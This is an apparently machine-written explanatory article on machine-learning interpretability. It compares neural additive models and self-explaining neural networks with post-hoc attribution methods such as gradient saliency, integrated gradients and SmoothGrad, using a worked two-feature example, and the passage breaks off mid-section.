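# Additive neural models and post-hoc attribution: when are explanations faithful and stable?

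## What separates a model that explains itself from one explained afterwards?

A machine-learning model is a function whose internal numbers a computer has set by fitting them to example data. It takes in features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns an output, such as a price or the probability of a disease. A large neural network has millions of internal numbers or more, and a doctor could read them all without learning why one patient got a high probability of disease. Researchers have two main ways to explain an output. They can restrict the model from the start so that its output is a sum of parts that people can inspect one at a time, or they can train whatever model predicts best and then run a second procedure that scores how much each feature mattered.

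Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, distinguish the two kinds of explanation by timing. A post-hoc ("after the fact") method measures the features' contributions once training is over, while a self-interpretable network computes them as an intermediate step of every prediction.

### Terms and a small example

The additive model is the plainest case of a model built for inspection. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write it for D features as

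f(x) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fD(xD)

where β0 is a constant and each remaining term is a component, or shape function. A component usually depends on a single feature, so anyone can draw it as a curve and see what the model does with that feature over its whole range.

A sum of curves can take any value, so a model that must output a probability treats the sum as a logit, a raw score that a fixed function converts to a probability between 0 and 1. In a two-class model, a logit of 0 becomes 50%, a logit of 2 about 88% and a logit of 3 about 95%. The parts add up only on the logit scale, so raising the logit by 1 adds about 23 percentage points for a patient at 50% but about 7 for a patient at 88%.

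A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline, a reference input that represents the feature being absent. The baseline might be zero, the average over the data or, for text, a mask token (a placeholder that replaces a word). The contribution is the value of the feature's component at the actual input minus its value at the baseline.

The following model is small enough to work through by hand:

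f(x1, x2) = 2·min(x1, 1) − x2², with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1)

The component for x1 rises with a slope of 2 until x1 reaches 1, then stays at 2. The component for x2 is zero at x2 = 0 and falls more and more steeply on either side. Both components are zero at the baseline. At the input they are 2 and −1, so these are the contributions of x1 and x2, and the output is 1. If the baseline were (1, 0) instead, x1 would contribute 0, even though the model and the input are the same.

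Suppose someone can run f but cannot read its formula, or the formula has a billion terms. Then f is a black box, a model whose internal computation does not show why it gave an output. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps to itself. A black box does not supply a score for each feature, but someone can compute one after training, which is called post-hoc attribution. The simplest scores come from the gradient, the list of slopes that show how fast the output changes when each feature alone moves slightly. Gradient saliency uses these slopes as scores. At (3, 1) the curve for x1 is flat, so its slope is 0 and gradient saliency gives x1 no weight, even though x1 contributes 2.

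Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, but writers differ on how much that requires. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) considers explanations that are themselves models, and uses faithfulness to mean that the explanation's predictions match the original model's as closely as possible. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) require the explanation to reflect the model's logic. This is a stricter requirement, because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons.

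An explanation has input stability if it changes little when the input changes slightly. It has retraining stability if it changes little when the model is retrained with a different random seed (which fixes the arbitrary choices in training) or a different sample of data. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation informative, because a procedure that returned the same scores for every input and every model would be perfectly stable but explain nothing.

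### Where the two approaches came from

Additive models predate the worry about neural networks. In the mid-1980s, statisticians typically predicted yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, in which the logit is a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's effect is a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each weighted feature with a smooth function of that feature. They estimated these functions from the data without fixing a formula in advance, for instance by fitting a short line to the neighbours of each data point, and centred each function so that its average was zero. They tried the method on breast cancer data, among others, and recommended it for uncovering nonlinear effects without "detective work". The curves were meant to describe data and suggest better models as much as to predict. Zhang and colleagues trace later additive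 models, which used boosted decision trees as components from 2012, and neural additive models from 2021, in which each component is a small neural network.

Saliency maps, by contrast, explain a network that has already been trained and that people can't interpret directly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained an image classifier on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and wanted to rank the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on the score for a given class. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would give this ranking, but the score is highly nonlinear, so they approximated it near that photograph with a linear function. The weights of this function are the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the pixels, which takes a single backward pass to compute. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with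 a similar technique from 2010.

They also used the maps to find objects in an image competition, and located them wrongly 46.4% of the time. The winner's error was 29.9%, but that system was trained on marked object positions, while theirs was trained only on class labels. So the maps carry information about where objects are. This doesn't show that they are faithful, because a map can highlight a dog whether or not the network relied on the dog. Later methods, such as SmoothGrad, mostly try to clean up or correct the raw gradient.

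### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must differ from the model on some possible inputs. By "explanation" she means a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. If the explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box and could replace it. The original would then have been an interpretable model all along. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no good reason to trust the explanation in any particular case.

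Rudin also argues, independently of her first point, that an explanation model can match a black box's predictions while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may well not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model could then give weight to race only because it fits the nonlinear relationship poorly. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

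An additive model avoids the dilemma because its explanation equals the model. In the small example, the two curves determine f. The pair of contributions (2, −1) is only a summary for one input, and nobody could reconstruct f from it. A report that gives an additive model's contributions without its curves therefore reintroduces some of the loss that Rudin objects to.

The argument is strong against imitation models but weaker against attribution, because a list of scores isn't meant to replicate anything. "The slope for x1 at (3, 1) is 0" is exactly true of f, though it leaves out nearly everything about f. An attribution can be incomplete and still be right about the one limited question it answers. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that explanations of single predictions are a distinct kind of tool, useful for generating testable hypotheses about a model.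 Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, goes further and defends outright falsehoods when they distort only what makes no difference to the purpose at hand. The ideal gas law works even though it treats gas particles as if they never interacted, and the London Tube map works even though it straightens the tunnels. But Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods often fail by this standard.

Some evidence suggests that post-hoc explanations help people despite their limits. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which they helped users predict how a model's output would respond to changed inputs. It cites another in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency masks than with the black box's output alone. The prediction experiment is more relevant to faithfulness,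 because users need to know something true about a model to predict its responses, whereas a mask might help a radiologist just by drawing attention to the right part of the lung. The paper also reports studies with contrary results, including one in which explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones.

Rudin also responds to the "limited question" reply, arguing that an explanation's answer can be too limited to be useful. She shows saliency maps of one photograph for two classes, Siberian husky and transverse flute, and the maps look essentially the same. Knowing which parts of an image the network uses does not tell anyone how it uses them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) formalizes this sort of complaint by defining how much a user learns about the function from the explanation, beyond what the prediction already revealed. With no assumptions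 about the function, or only weak ones, common post-hoc explanations are uninformative. They become informative once the user knows that the function is simple or robust enough. In the small example, a slope of 0 at x1 = 3 is compatible with any value at x1 = 0, unless the user already knows something about how sharply f can bend. It seems fair to reply to Rudin that an attribution can be true of a black box, but that what anyone can conclude from it depends on what they already know about the model.

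### "Interpretable" has several meanings

Calling additive models interpretable and black boxes uninterpretable is too simple, because interpretability has several meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote that it "is not a monolithic concept" and distinguished between these meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and step through the calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, and can mean, for example, a proof that training will arrive at a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation is a separate notion, and may reveal nothing about the model's mechanism.

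The small example is simulatable and decomposable. With ten thousand components it would still be a sum of curves, but nobody could simulate it. Lipton points out that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a linear model of very high dimension. The weights of a decomposable model are also easy to misread. In a linear model of flu risk, the sign of the weight on vaccination can depend on whether the features also include old age or immune deficiency.

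Zhang and colleagues extend the warning to neural additive models and urge restraint in calling them interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use, mainly because different sets of curves can predict almost equally well. The curves of one trained model may therefore not describe the data correctly. Predictable behaviour may be enough for automating a decision, but someone who wants to learn about the data should not rely on one set of curves.

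Other "inherently interpretable" designs have fared worse. Attention, a mechanism that gives each part of a text a visible weight, was for a time a popular built-in explanation, but only part of the model could be inspected. Madsen and colleagues explain that the weights apply to intermediate quantities that a black-box network has already computed by mixing the words together, so a large weight on a position need not mean that the word there was important.

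Researchers use the terms for this distinction differently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) tabulates definitions from thirteen publications. In one, interpretability depends on the reader, so a model can be interpretable for one person and not for another; in Rudin's, it is mostly a constraint on the model's form. Ji and colleagues treat "ante-hoc" and "inherently interpretable" as synonyms, while *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) distinguishes them. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, found no consistent definition or test of inherent explainability in the literature and proposed one of their own.

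*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a more workable approach by defining interpretability relative to a stated attribution, a stated family of input changes (such as masking a word) and a tolerance, rather than as a property of the model alone. The attribution must predict, to within the tolerance, how far each change will move the logit before anyone runs the changed input. Training must also have prepared the model for that kind of change.

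For both additive models and post-hoc attribution, whether an explanation holds depends on the model, the question and the kind of change. In the small example, if x1 drops from 3 to its baseline value of 0, the contribution of 2 correctly predicts that the output will fall by 2, from 1 to −1, while the slope of 0 wrongly predicts no change. If x1 drops from 3 to 2, the output stays at 1, as the slope predicts, but the contribution alone can't be used to predict this. Neither number can predict the effect of retraining, which might make the curve for x1 level off somewhere else.

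## How does an additive neural network explain its own predictions?

Additive neural networks differ mainly in what each term of the sum can depend on. In a neural additive model (NAM), each term depends on a single feature, whereas in a self-explaining neural network (SENN), each term has a coefficient that can depend on all the features. An explanation from a SENN that is exact for one input may therefore be misleading for another.

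### The neural additive model

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) kept the formula of the older additive models and made each component a small neural network. A typical network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 parameters. The networks are not connected to each other, so the network for age has no access to blood pressure.

Each network in the model takes the value of one feature and returns one number. The model adds these numbers to a constant, and a link function relates the sum to the output. When the model predicts a house price, the link is the identity, so the sum is the prediction. When it predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is a logit, which the logistic function converts to a probability.

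Training adjusts all the networks together. For each batch of examples, the computer measures the prediction error, uses backpropagation to work out how that error would change with each weight in each network, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Hastie and Tibshirani's procedure instead cycled through the features, refitting each component to what the others had left unexplained. In both cases the components are independent only once training is over, so the shape of the curve for age depends partly on what the curve for blood pressure already accounts for.

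The quantity that training minimises has extra terms besides the prediction error:

loss = prediction error + λ1 · (average squared output of the components) + λ2 · (size of the weights)

The λ1 term keeps a component near zero unless the data support something else. Agarwal and colleagues could also use feature dropout, which switches off whole feature networks at random during training. When two features are correlated, an additive model can shift a contribution from one to the other without changing its predictions much, a problem called concurvity. Feature dropout encourages the model to spread the contribution over both. But Agarwal and colleagues chose the dropout rate by predictive performance, and the best rate was zero on four of their five datasets, so tuning for accuracy does little to settle which explanation the model ends up with.

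### From components to explanations

Adding 5 to one component and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged, so the heights of the curves are arbitrary until a convention fixes them. Agarwal and colleagues subtract from each component its average over the training data and add these averages to the constant. In the earlier example, f(x1, x2) = 2·min(x1, 1) − x2², if the training data are the four points (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1), the component for x1 averages 1 and the component for x2 averages −0.5. After centring, the constant is 0.5 and the scores at (3, 1) are 2 − 1 = 1 and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the prediction is still 1.

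A centred score compares a component's value at an input with the component's average value, not with its value at the average input. The average input here is (1.5, 0.5), where the component for x1 has already levelled off at 2. Against that baseline, x1 contributes 0, whereas its centred score is 1. Both numbers are correct, and anyone who reports one should say which it is.

A set of curves, one for each feature, explains a whole NAM. Agarwal and colleagues train many copies of the model, draw each copy's curves as faint lines, and shade the background to show how much data there is in each region. Where the lines spread apart, the copies disagree, usually because there are few data points. The height of each curve at a person's feature values explains the prediction for that person. For one applicant with a high credit score, the most important features were an average credit history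 of 235 months and no use of the available revolving credit.

Agarwal and colleagues trained an additive neural network on the MIMIC-II hospital records to predict deaths in intensive care. One of its curves shows risk against the PF ratio, a measure of how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood, and the risk drops abruptly at 332. Most patients had never had the measurement, and their missing values had been filled in with the mean, which was 332. Doctors had mostly skipped the test for patients who seemed fine, so these patients really were at lower risk. The curve describes exactly what the model does, and it exposed a quirk of the data that would be hard to find in a black box, but it doesn't explain why the pattern exists. Agarwal and colleagues needed medical knowledge to guess that dips in risk at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 come from treatments that doctors start at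 those levels, and they warn that the curves don't predict what lowering a patient's blood pressure would do.

Separate components also make the model editable. A NAM trained on the COMPAS rearrest data predicted a higher risk for Black defendants than for white or Asian defendants, and the race curve showed this directly. Agarwal and colleagues suggest setting that curve to zero after training, which somewhat reduces accuracy. They advise against training without race, because its effect would then probably spread to features correlated with race, where it is harder to see.

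In their review of additive models, Zhang and colleagues give two formulas for expressing a feature's importance as a single number. The one they attribute to the NAM is the average distance of a component from its mean. GAMI-Net, a related network from 2021, uses the variance, which averages squared distances. In the example with four data points, the NAM scores are 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, while the variances are 4/3 and 1/3, so x1 looks either two or four times as important as x2. The two formulas can even rank features in opposite orders. Suppose that, among 100 patients, one component is +1 for half and −1 for the other half, while a second component is +10 for one patient, −10 for another and zero for the other 98. The NAM score ranks the first component higher (1 against 0.2), but the variance ranks the second higher (about 2 against 1). Although the curves are exact, an importance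 score depends on what one wants to summarise about them.

### The ExU unit

Real components sometimes have to jump. House prices in California change sharply with longitude near San Francisco and Los Angeles, for example. An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Networks of such units tend to produce smooth curves. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed the exp-centred or ExU unit, which computes

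activation( e^w · (x − b) )

where training sets w and b. A weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55, so a small change in w produces a steep jump. They combined this with a ReLU capped at some value n. With a cap of 1 and w = 4, the unit goes from 0 to 1 within a window about 0.018 wide and is flat everywhere else. With w = 0 and b = 0 it rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and twice that is the x1 component of the small example, for positive x1.

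A test of the idea used 100 points on a line, each with a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and 100 yes-or-no labels drawn from that probability. Ordinary networks trained on small batches smoothed over the jumps in probability between neighbouring points, while ExU networks followed them closely. The data contained only noise, so the test measures whether a network can overfit. On real data, ExU networks needed strong regularisation, meaning penalties and random omissions that discourage complicated curves.

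Zhang and colleagues write that ordinary ReLU units appear to work better in practice, citing *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2023). On synthetic data with known components, the original NAM produced jumpy curves that followed the noise, even for a feature with no effect. An explanation with spurious jumps is still faithful to the model, but people may invent reasons for the jumps.

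In *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2022) give one reason ExU units can be hard to train. Since e^w is always positive, an ExU unit has zero output and zero gradient for every input below b, so examples in that region cannot correct it. An ordinary unit can have a negative weight, which lets it respond to inputs below b. The cap on the ExU unit's output makes the problem worse, because inputs large enough to reach the cap also give no gradient.

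The original results were already mixed. ExU and ordinary ReLU units scored about the same on MIMIC-II, and ExU did somewhat better on a credit card fraud dataset. On the house price data, where the jumps are real, the best settings that Agarwal and colleagues list use ordinary ReLU units, so these units can evidently produce the jumps. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) still uses ExU, but with smooth activations in place of the capped ReLU. It seems best to use ReLU by default and ExU as an option for curves that need local detail.

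### Accuracy in 2021

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with simpler and more complex models on several datasets. In the table, AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones (higher is better), and error is root-mean-square error (lower is better). An explainable boosting machine is an additive model whose components are sums of many small decision trees. XGBoost also combines trees, but without the additive restriction.

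| Model | Intensive-care deaths, AUC | Card fraud, AUC | House prices, error | Credit scores, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Full neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

NAMs and boosting machines performed about equally, with differences smaller than the variation between test splits. Using curves instead of straight lines made a large difference on three of the four datasets. On house prices, the curves closed about 70% of the gap between linear regression and the full network. The remaining 30% presumably reflects interactions, such as latitude and longitude together determining a location. The NAM figures come from averaging 20 trained models. The averaged model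 can still be explained in the same way, because it is also a sum of curves, each the average of the 20 models' curves for that feature.

### What the variants change

A separate network for every feature is wasteful when there are many features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, train one network that produces a set of shared functions s1, s2, … and build every component as a weighted mixture of them:

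fi(xi) = ai1·s1(xi) + ai2·s2(xi) + …

If the shared functions were min(x, 1) and x², the small example would need only the weights (2, 0) for x1 and (0, −1) for x2. With the 100 shared functions they recommend, each additional feature adds about 100 parameters rather than 6,400. The two models are similar in size at around ten features. At 278 features the neural basis model was about five times smaller, and on a collection of news articles with 146,016 word features it was the only neural additive model they could train. Its curves also varied less when retrained on the house prices with 100 different random seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.20 against 0.99 for the NAM. They attribute this to the shared network, which learns from all the features and so can draw on the others' data where one feature has little. The weights and shared functions are fixed at prediction time, so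 the components remain as separate as in a NAM.

NODE-GAM, by Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, builds its components from decision trees trained by gradient descent. Using trees seems to make little difference to accuracy. Radenovic and colleagues' model beat NODE-GAM on seven of eight datasets, but mostly by tiny margins.

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, simplify the components further. They pass each feature through about 100 fixed cosine functions and train only the weights on these, which approximates a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for smooth unknown functions. On the credit data, their model has 3,901 trainable parameters, compared with 262,000 for a NAM. The training problem is convex, meaning that it has no local solutions worse than the best one, so the result doesn't depend on where training starts. This removes one of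 the two sources of retraining instability, but a new sample of data can still change the curves.

Bouchiat and colleagues use a Bayesian method to estimate a range of plausible curves for each feature, which they draw as a band. The method also learns how strongly to pull each feature's network towards zero, and can switch off a feature that adds nothing. On intensive-care data it switched off bicarbonate because another measurement, the anion gap, carried the same information. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from the flat curve that bicarbonate is unrelated to the risk.

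The band for a feature leaves out the uncertainty about how much of an effect belongs to that feature and how much to a correlated one, because Bouchiat and colleagues compute the uncertainty of each network while holding the others fixed. If only the sum of two components is known, one can go up while the other goes down, and a sound joint estimate would show both as very uncertain. They didn't want the bands to reflect such shifts.

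### Interaction terms

A sum of single-feature curves cannot represent an interaction between features. The usual remedy is to add two-feature components fij(xi, xj), which can be drawn as heat maps. If the small example had an extra term x1·x2, that term would be 3 at (3, 1) and the output would be 4. The model assigns this 3 to the pair without dividing it between x1 and x2.

The number of feature pairs rises from 45 with ten features to 38,503 with 278. Bouchiat and colleagues first train the single-feature networks, then use the estimated uncertainty to find pairs of networks whose output weights are strongly correlated, and add networks for the top ten pairs. On one intensive-care dataset, this raised the AUC from 79.6% to 80.2%, close to the 80.6% of an unrestricted tree model. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) adds feature selection and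 interactions to both NAMs and neural basis models.

Kim and colleagues found a way to include interactions of any order without listing them. Each feature network returns a vector instead of one number, and the model multiplies the vectors of different features entry by entry. For pairs, the trick is the identity

sum of all products of two different numbers = ½ · [ (sum)² − (sum of squares) ]

For 1, 2 and 3, the pairwise products are 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. The formula also gives ½·(36 − 14) = 11, where 36 is the square of the sum and 14 is the sum of the squares. A similar recursion handles higher orders, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of features rather than the number of feature combinations. Subtracting the squares also improves the explanation. An earlier method kept them, and it assigned a large positive effect to being a smoker and a negative effect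 to being a smoker *squared*, which is meaningless for a yes-or-no feature.

Letting each component take more features makes an additive model more accurate but harder to interpret. On a dataset of forest types, Radenovic and colleagues got 74% accuracy with single features, 89% with pairs and 96% with triplets, compared with 97% for an unrestricted network. But they don't consider the triplet model interpretable, because a function of three features is so hard to visualise. If one component takes all the features, the model is still technically additive, but it is a black box again.

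### Moving the link function

Some predicted quantities must be positive, such as the parameters that describe a prediction's uncertainty. A common way to keep them positive is to use the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), as the link function. *EVINAM* (Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each feature's term and then adds the results, so that the contributions sum to the final quantity. The order matters because, with two terms equal to 1, applying softplus to each and then adding gives 2.63, while applying it to their sum gives 2.13.

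Moving the function changes the model itself, not just how it is displayed. On five regression datasets, the changed model predicted about as well as the usual arrangement. In classification, the full method did much worse on some datasets, recognising letters with 48% accuracy compared with 88% for an ensemble of NAMs. The two also differ in how they were trained, so moving the function may not be the cause.

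### Self-explaining neural networks

NAMs need features that mean something one at a time. A single pixel doesn't, and its effect depends on the pixels around it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start instead from a linear model, in which each feature has a constant coefficient, and relax it in two ways. They let the coefficients vary with the input, and they replace raw features with concepts:

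f(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + … + θk(x)·hk(x)

Here hi(x) is how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θi(x) is the concept's coefficient for that input. One network computes the concepts and another, usually larger, computes the coefficients. The explanation is the list of concepts with their coefficients.

This formula alone does not explain a prediction, because any function can be written in this form in infinitely many ways. Let the concepts be the raw features, h(x) = x, and take the small example at (3, 1), where the output is 1. Three different sets of coefficients all give exactly this output. The coefficients (1/3, 0) give terms of 1 and 0, which assigns the whole output to x1, while (0, 1) assigns it all to x2. The coefficients (2/3, −1) give terms of 2 and −1, which are the contributions from the additive model.

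Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rule most of them out by requiring the coefficients to behave like the coefficients of a linear model near each input. If θ really were constant there, the chain rule would give

∇f(x) = θᵀ J_h(x)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the features and J_h is the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every concept with respect to every feature. Since θ is not constant, the product rule adds a term:

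∇f(x) = θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x) + h(x)ᵀ J_θ(x)

The last part is the change in the output that comes from the coefficients themselves moving. The penalty is the size of that part:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖ = ‖h(x)ᵀ J_θ(x)‖

Training uses the left-hand side because software can compute all of its parts automatically. When the left-hand side is zero, the coefficients correctly predict how the output responds to very small changes in the input.

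At (3, 1) in the small example, the gradient is (0, −2), and J_h is the identity because the concepts are the features. The penalty is then the distance between the coefficients and (0, −2). It is about 2.0 for (1/3, 0), 3.0 for (0, 1) and 1.2 for (2/3, −1), so the additive split has the lowest penalty of the three. The penalty can't reach zero, because that would require the coefficients (0, −2), whose terms add up to −2 when the output is 1. A strong enough penalty would therefore change the function f as well as how the network splits it into terms.

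The complete training loss is

prediction error + λ · penalty + ξ · reconstruction error

The reconstruction error applies when the network learns its own concepts. A decoder has to rebuild the input from these concepts, so they must retain the input's main information, and a sparsity requirement keeps them from overlapping too much. People then interpret each concept by looking at the training examples in which it is strongest. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, as in a 7. When an image classifier labelled a deer as a ship, its explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer". These interpretations are guesses from a few pictures, and the loss doesn't measure whether they are correct.

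The parameter λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and steady coefficients. On the digits, accuracy fell only from 99.1% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried. On some other datasets, a moderate penalty improved accuracy. They also found that their model's explanations changed less under small changes to the input than those of post-hoc methods.

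### Fixed components and input-dependent coefficients

In a NAM, the term for x1 depends only on x1, but in a SENN it can also depend on the other features, even if the penalty is zero. For example, the distance from the origin, f(x) = √(x1² + x2²), can be written as a SENN with h(x) = x and the coefficients θ1 = x1/f(x) and θ2 = x2/f(x). At (3, 4), the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.8, and the terms are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to the output of 5. Setting x2 to 0 lowers the output to 3, because the coefficient of x1 rises from 0.6 to 1 although x1 hasn't changed. Someone who read the terms as contributions would have expected the output to fall by 3.2, to 1.8.

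The penalty doesn't detect this because changes in the two coefficients cancel in the sum h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x), so the penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin, where the gradient is undefined. The coefficients are still accurate for small changes. Raising x2 from 4 to 4.1 raises the output by 0.08, as the coefficient of 0.8 predicts. They are wrong only for the larger change, which is the kind people usually mean when they ask what would happen without a feature.

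"Removing" a feature can also mean two different things. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set its coefficient to zero, which deletes only its term from the sum. Giving the network an input without the feature is different, because the network would then recompute all the other coefficients. In a NAM with centred components, the two operations give the same result if the feature's replacement value is one where its curve is zero, because the other components don't change.

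In return, a SENN can represent functions that a NAM could only approximate, such as the distance function above, which no sum of single-feature curves equals. Pairwise components could also represent it exactly, with one fixed surface over x1 and x2 that people could draw once and use for every input, but each pair of interacting features would need its own surface. Learned concepts add another step between the terms and the raw input. In an image classifier, each hi(x) may depend on the whole picture, so even a constant coefficient would tie a term to a concept and not to particular pixels. The same is true of language models with a layer of concepts, where a concept's strength can depend on every word in the text so far.

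## What do gradient saliency and SmoothGrad measure?

The coefficients of a SENN behave like slopes because training penalises departures from that behaviour. Gradient methods start from the slopes of an ordinary network, which exist without such a penalty. These methods differ in the inputs at which they take the slopes and in whether they multiply the slopes by the size of a change in the input.

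### The formulas

Let f be the score that needs explaining (usually the logit of one class), x the input and x′ the baseline. Gradient saliency gives feature i the score

∂f(x) / ∂xi

The sign of this slope can depend on context. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a network that recognises balls. Brightening the ball's pixels raises the score if the background is dark and lowers it if the background is bright. They found that maps of photographs looked clearer when they dropped the sign.

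Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

xi · ∂f(x) / ∂xi

In a linear model, a feature's gradient multiplied by its value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. The implied baseline is zero, so a feature with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. If black pixels have the value 0, the map can't highlight a black ball, even when the network recognised the ball correctly.

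Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which use slopes from the whole straight line between the baseline and the input:

(xi − xi′) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in the feature. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Computing them takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

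SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σ ∂f(x + zk) / ∂xi

Each zk is a fresh draw of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ, added independently to every feature. In the SmoothGrad paper, maps for photographs looked best with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond 50 copies.

### The small example at (3, 1)

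For f(x1, x2) = 2·min(x1, 1) − x2², with baseline (0, 0), the gradient at (3, 1) is (0, −2). Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same result, because 0·3 = 0 and −2·1 = −2.

Integrated gradients multiplies each input's change by its average slope along the path. As x1 goes from 0 to 3, its slope is 2 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, which averages 2/3, so its attribution is 3 · 2/3 = 2. The slope for x2 goes steadily from 0 to −2, which averages −1, so its attribution is 1 · (−1) = −1.

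| Quantity | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient saliency | 0 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −2 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.05 | −2 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 2 | 0.32 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −1 |

Gradient saliency misses x1's contribution of 2. It is also wrong by a factor of two about the effect of removing x2, which raises the output by 1. Gradients measure slopes, not contributions, even for an additive model whose contributions can be read off the curves. Sundararajan and colleagues use almost the same function as a counterexample to the gradient: 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1), or half of the x1 component. They argue that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero score.

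Integrated gradients match the feature contributions of every additive model. Each component's slope depends only on its own feature, so adding up the slopes along any path from the baseline to the input gives the component's total change. When features interact, the result can depend on the path. For min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the straight line assigns the whole output of 1 to x1. Changing one feature at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one of these results seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude more generally that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want researchers to report choices such as the baseline and the path along with the scores.

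### SmoothGrad explains a smoothed copy of the model

Define a new function whose value at x is the average output of f over noisy copies of x:

fσ(x) = E[ f(x + z) ]

This is a blurred version of f. For networks made of standard units, averaging and taking slopes can happen in either order, so

∇fσ(x) = E[ ∇f(x + z) ]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. As the number of noisy copies grows, its map therefore converges to the gradient of fσ, a different function from f.

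In the small example, blurring lowers the x2 curve by σ² everywhere without changing its slopes, so the score for x2 stays at −2. Blurring also turns the sharp corner in the x1 curve into a gradual bend. The original x1 curve has slope 2 below 1 and is flat above it, so the score for x1 is 2 times the probability that the noise moves x1 from 3 to below 1. That probability is 2.3% for σ = 1 and 15.9% for σ = 2, which gives the scores of 0.05 and 0.32. As the noise grows, the score approaches 1 but never exceeds it, because at least half of the noisy copies land on the flat side.

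These noise levels are already large. If x1 ranges from 0 to 3, noise at 20% of the range means σ = 0.6, which gives x1 a score below 0.001. The score also depends on the number of copies. Even with 50 copies at σ = 1, there is a 32% chance that none has x1 below 1, in which case SmoothGrad gives x1 a score of exactly zero. The blurred function's outputs can also differ considerably from the original's. At (3, 1), f is 1, but the blurred function is about −0.02 for σ = 1 and −3.3 for σ = 2.

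There is another way to read a SmoothGrad score. Integration by parts turns the average slope into an expression that contains only outputs:

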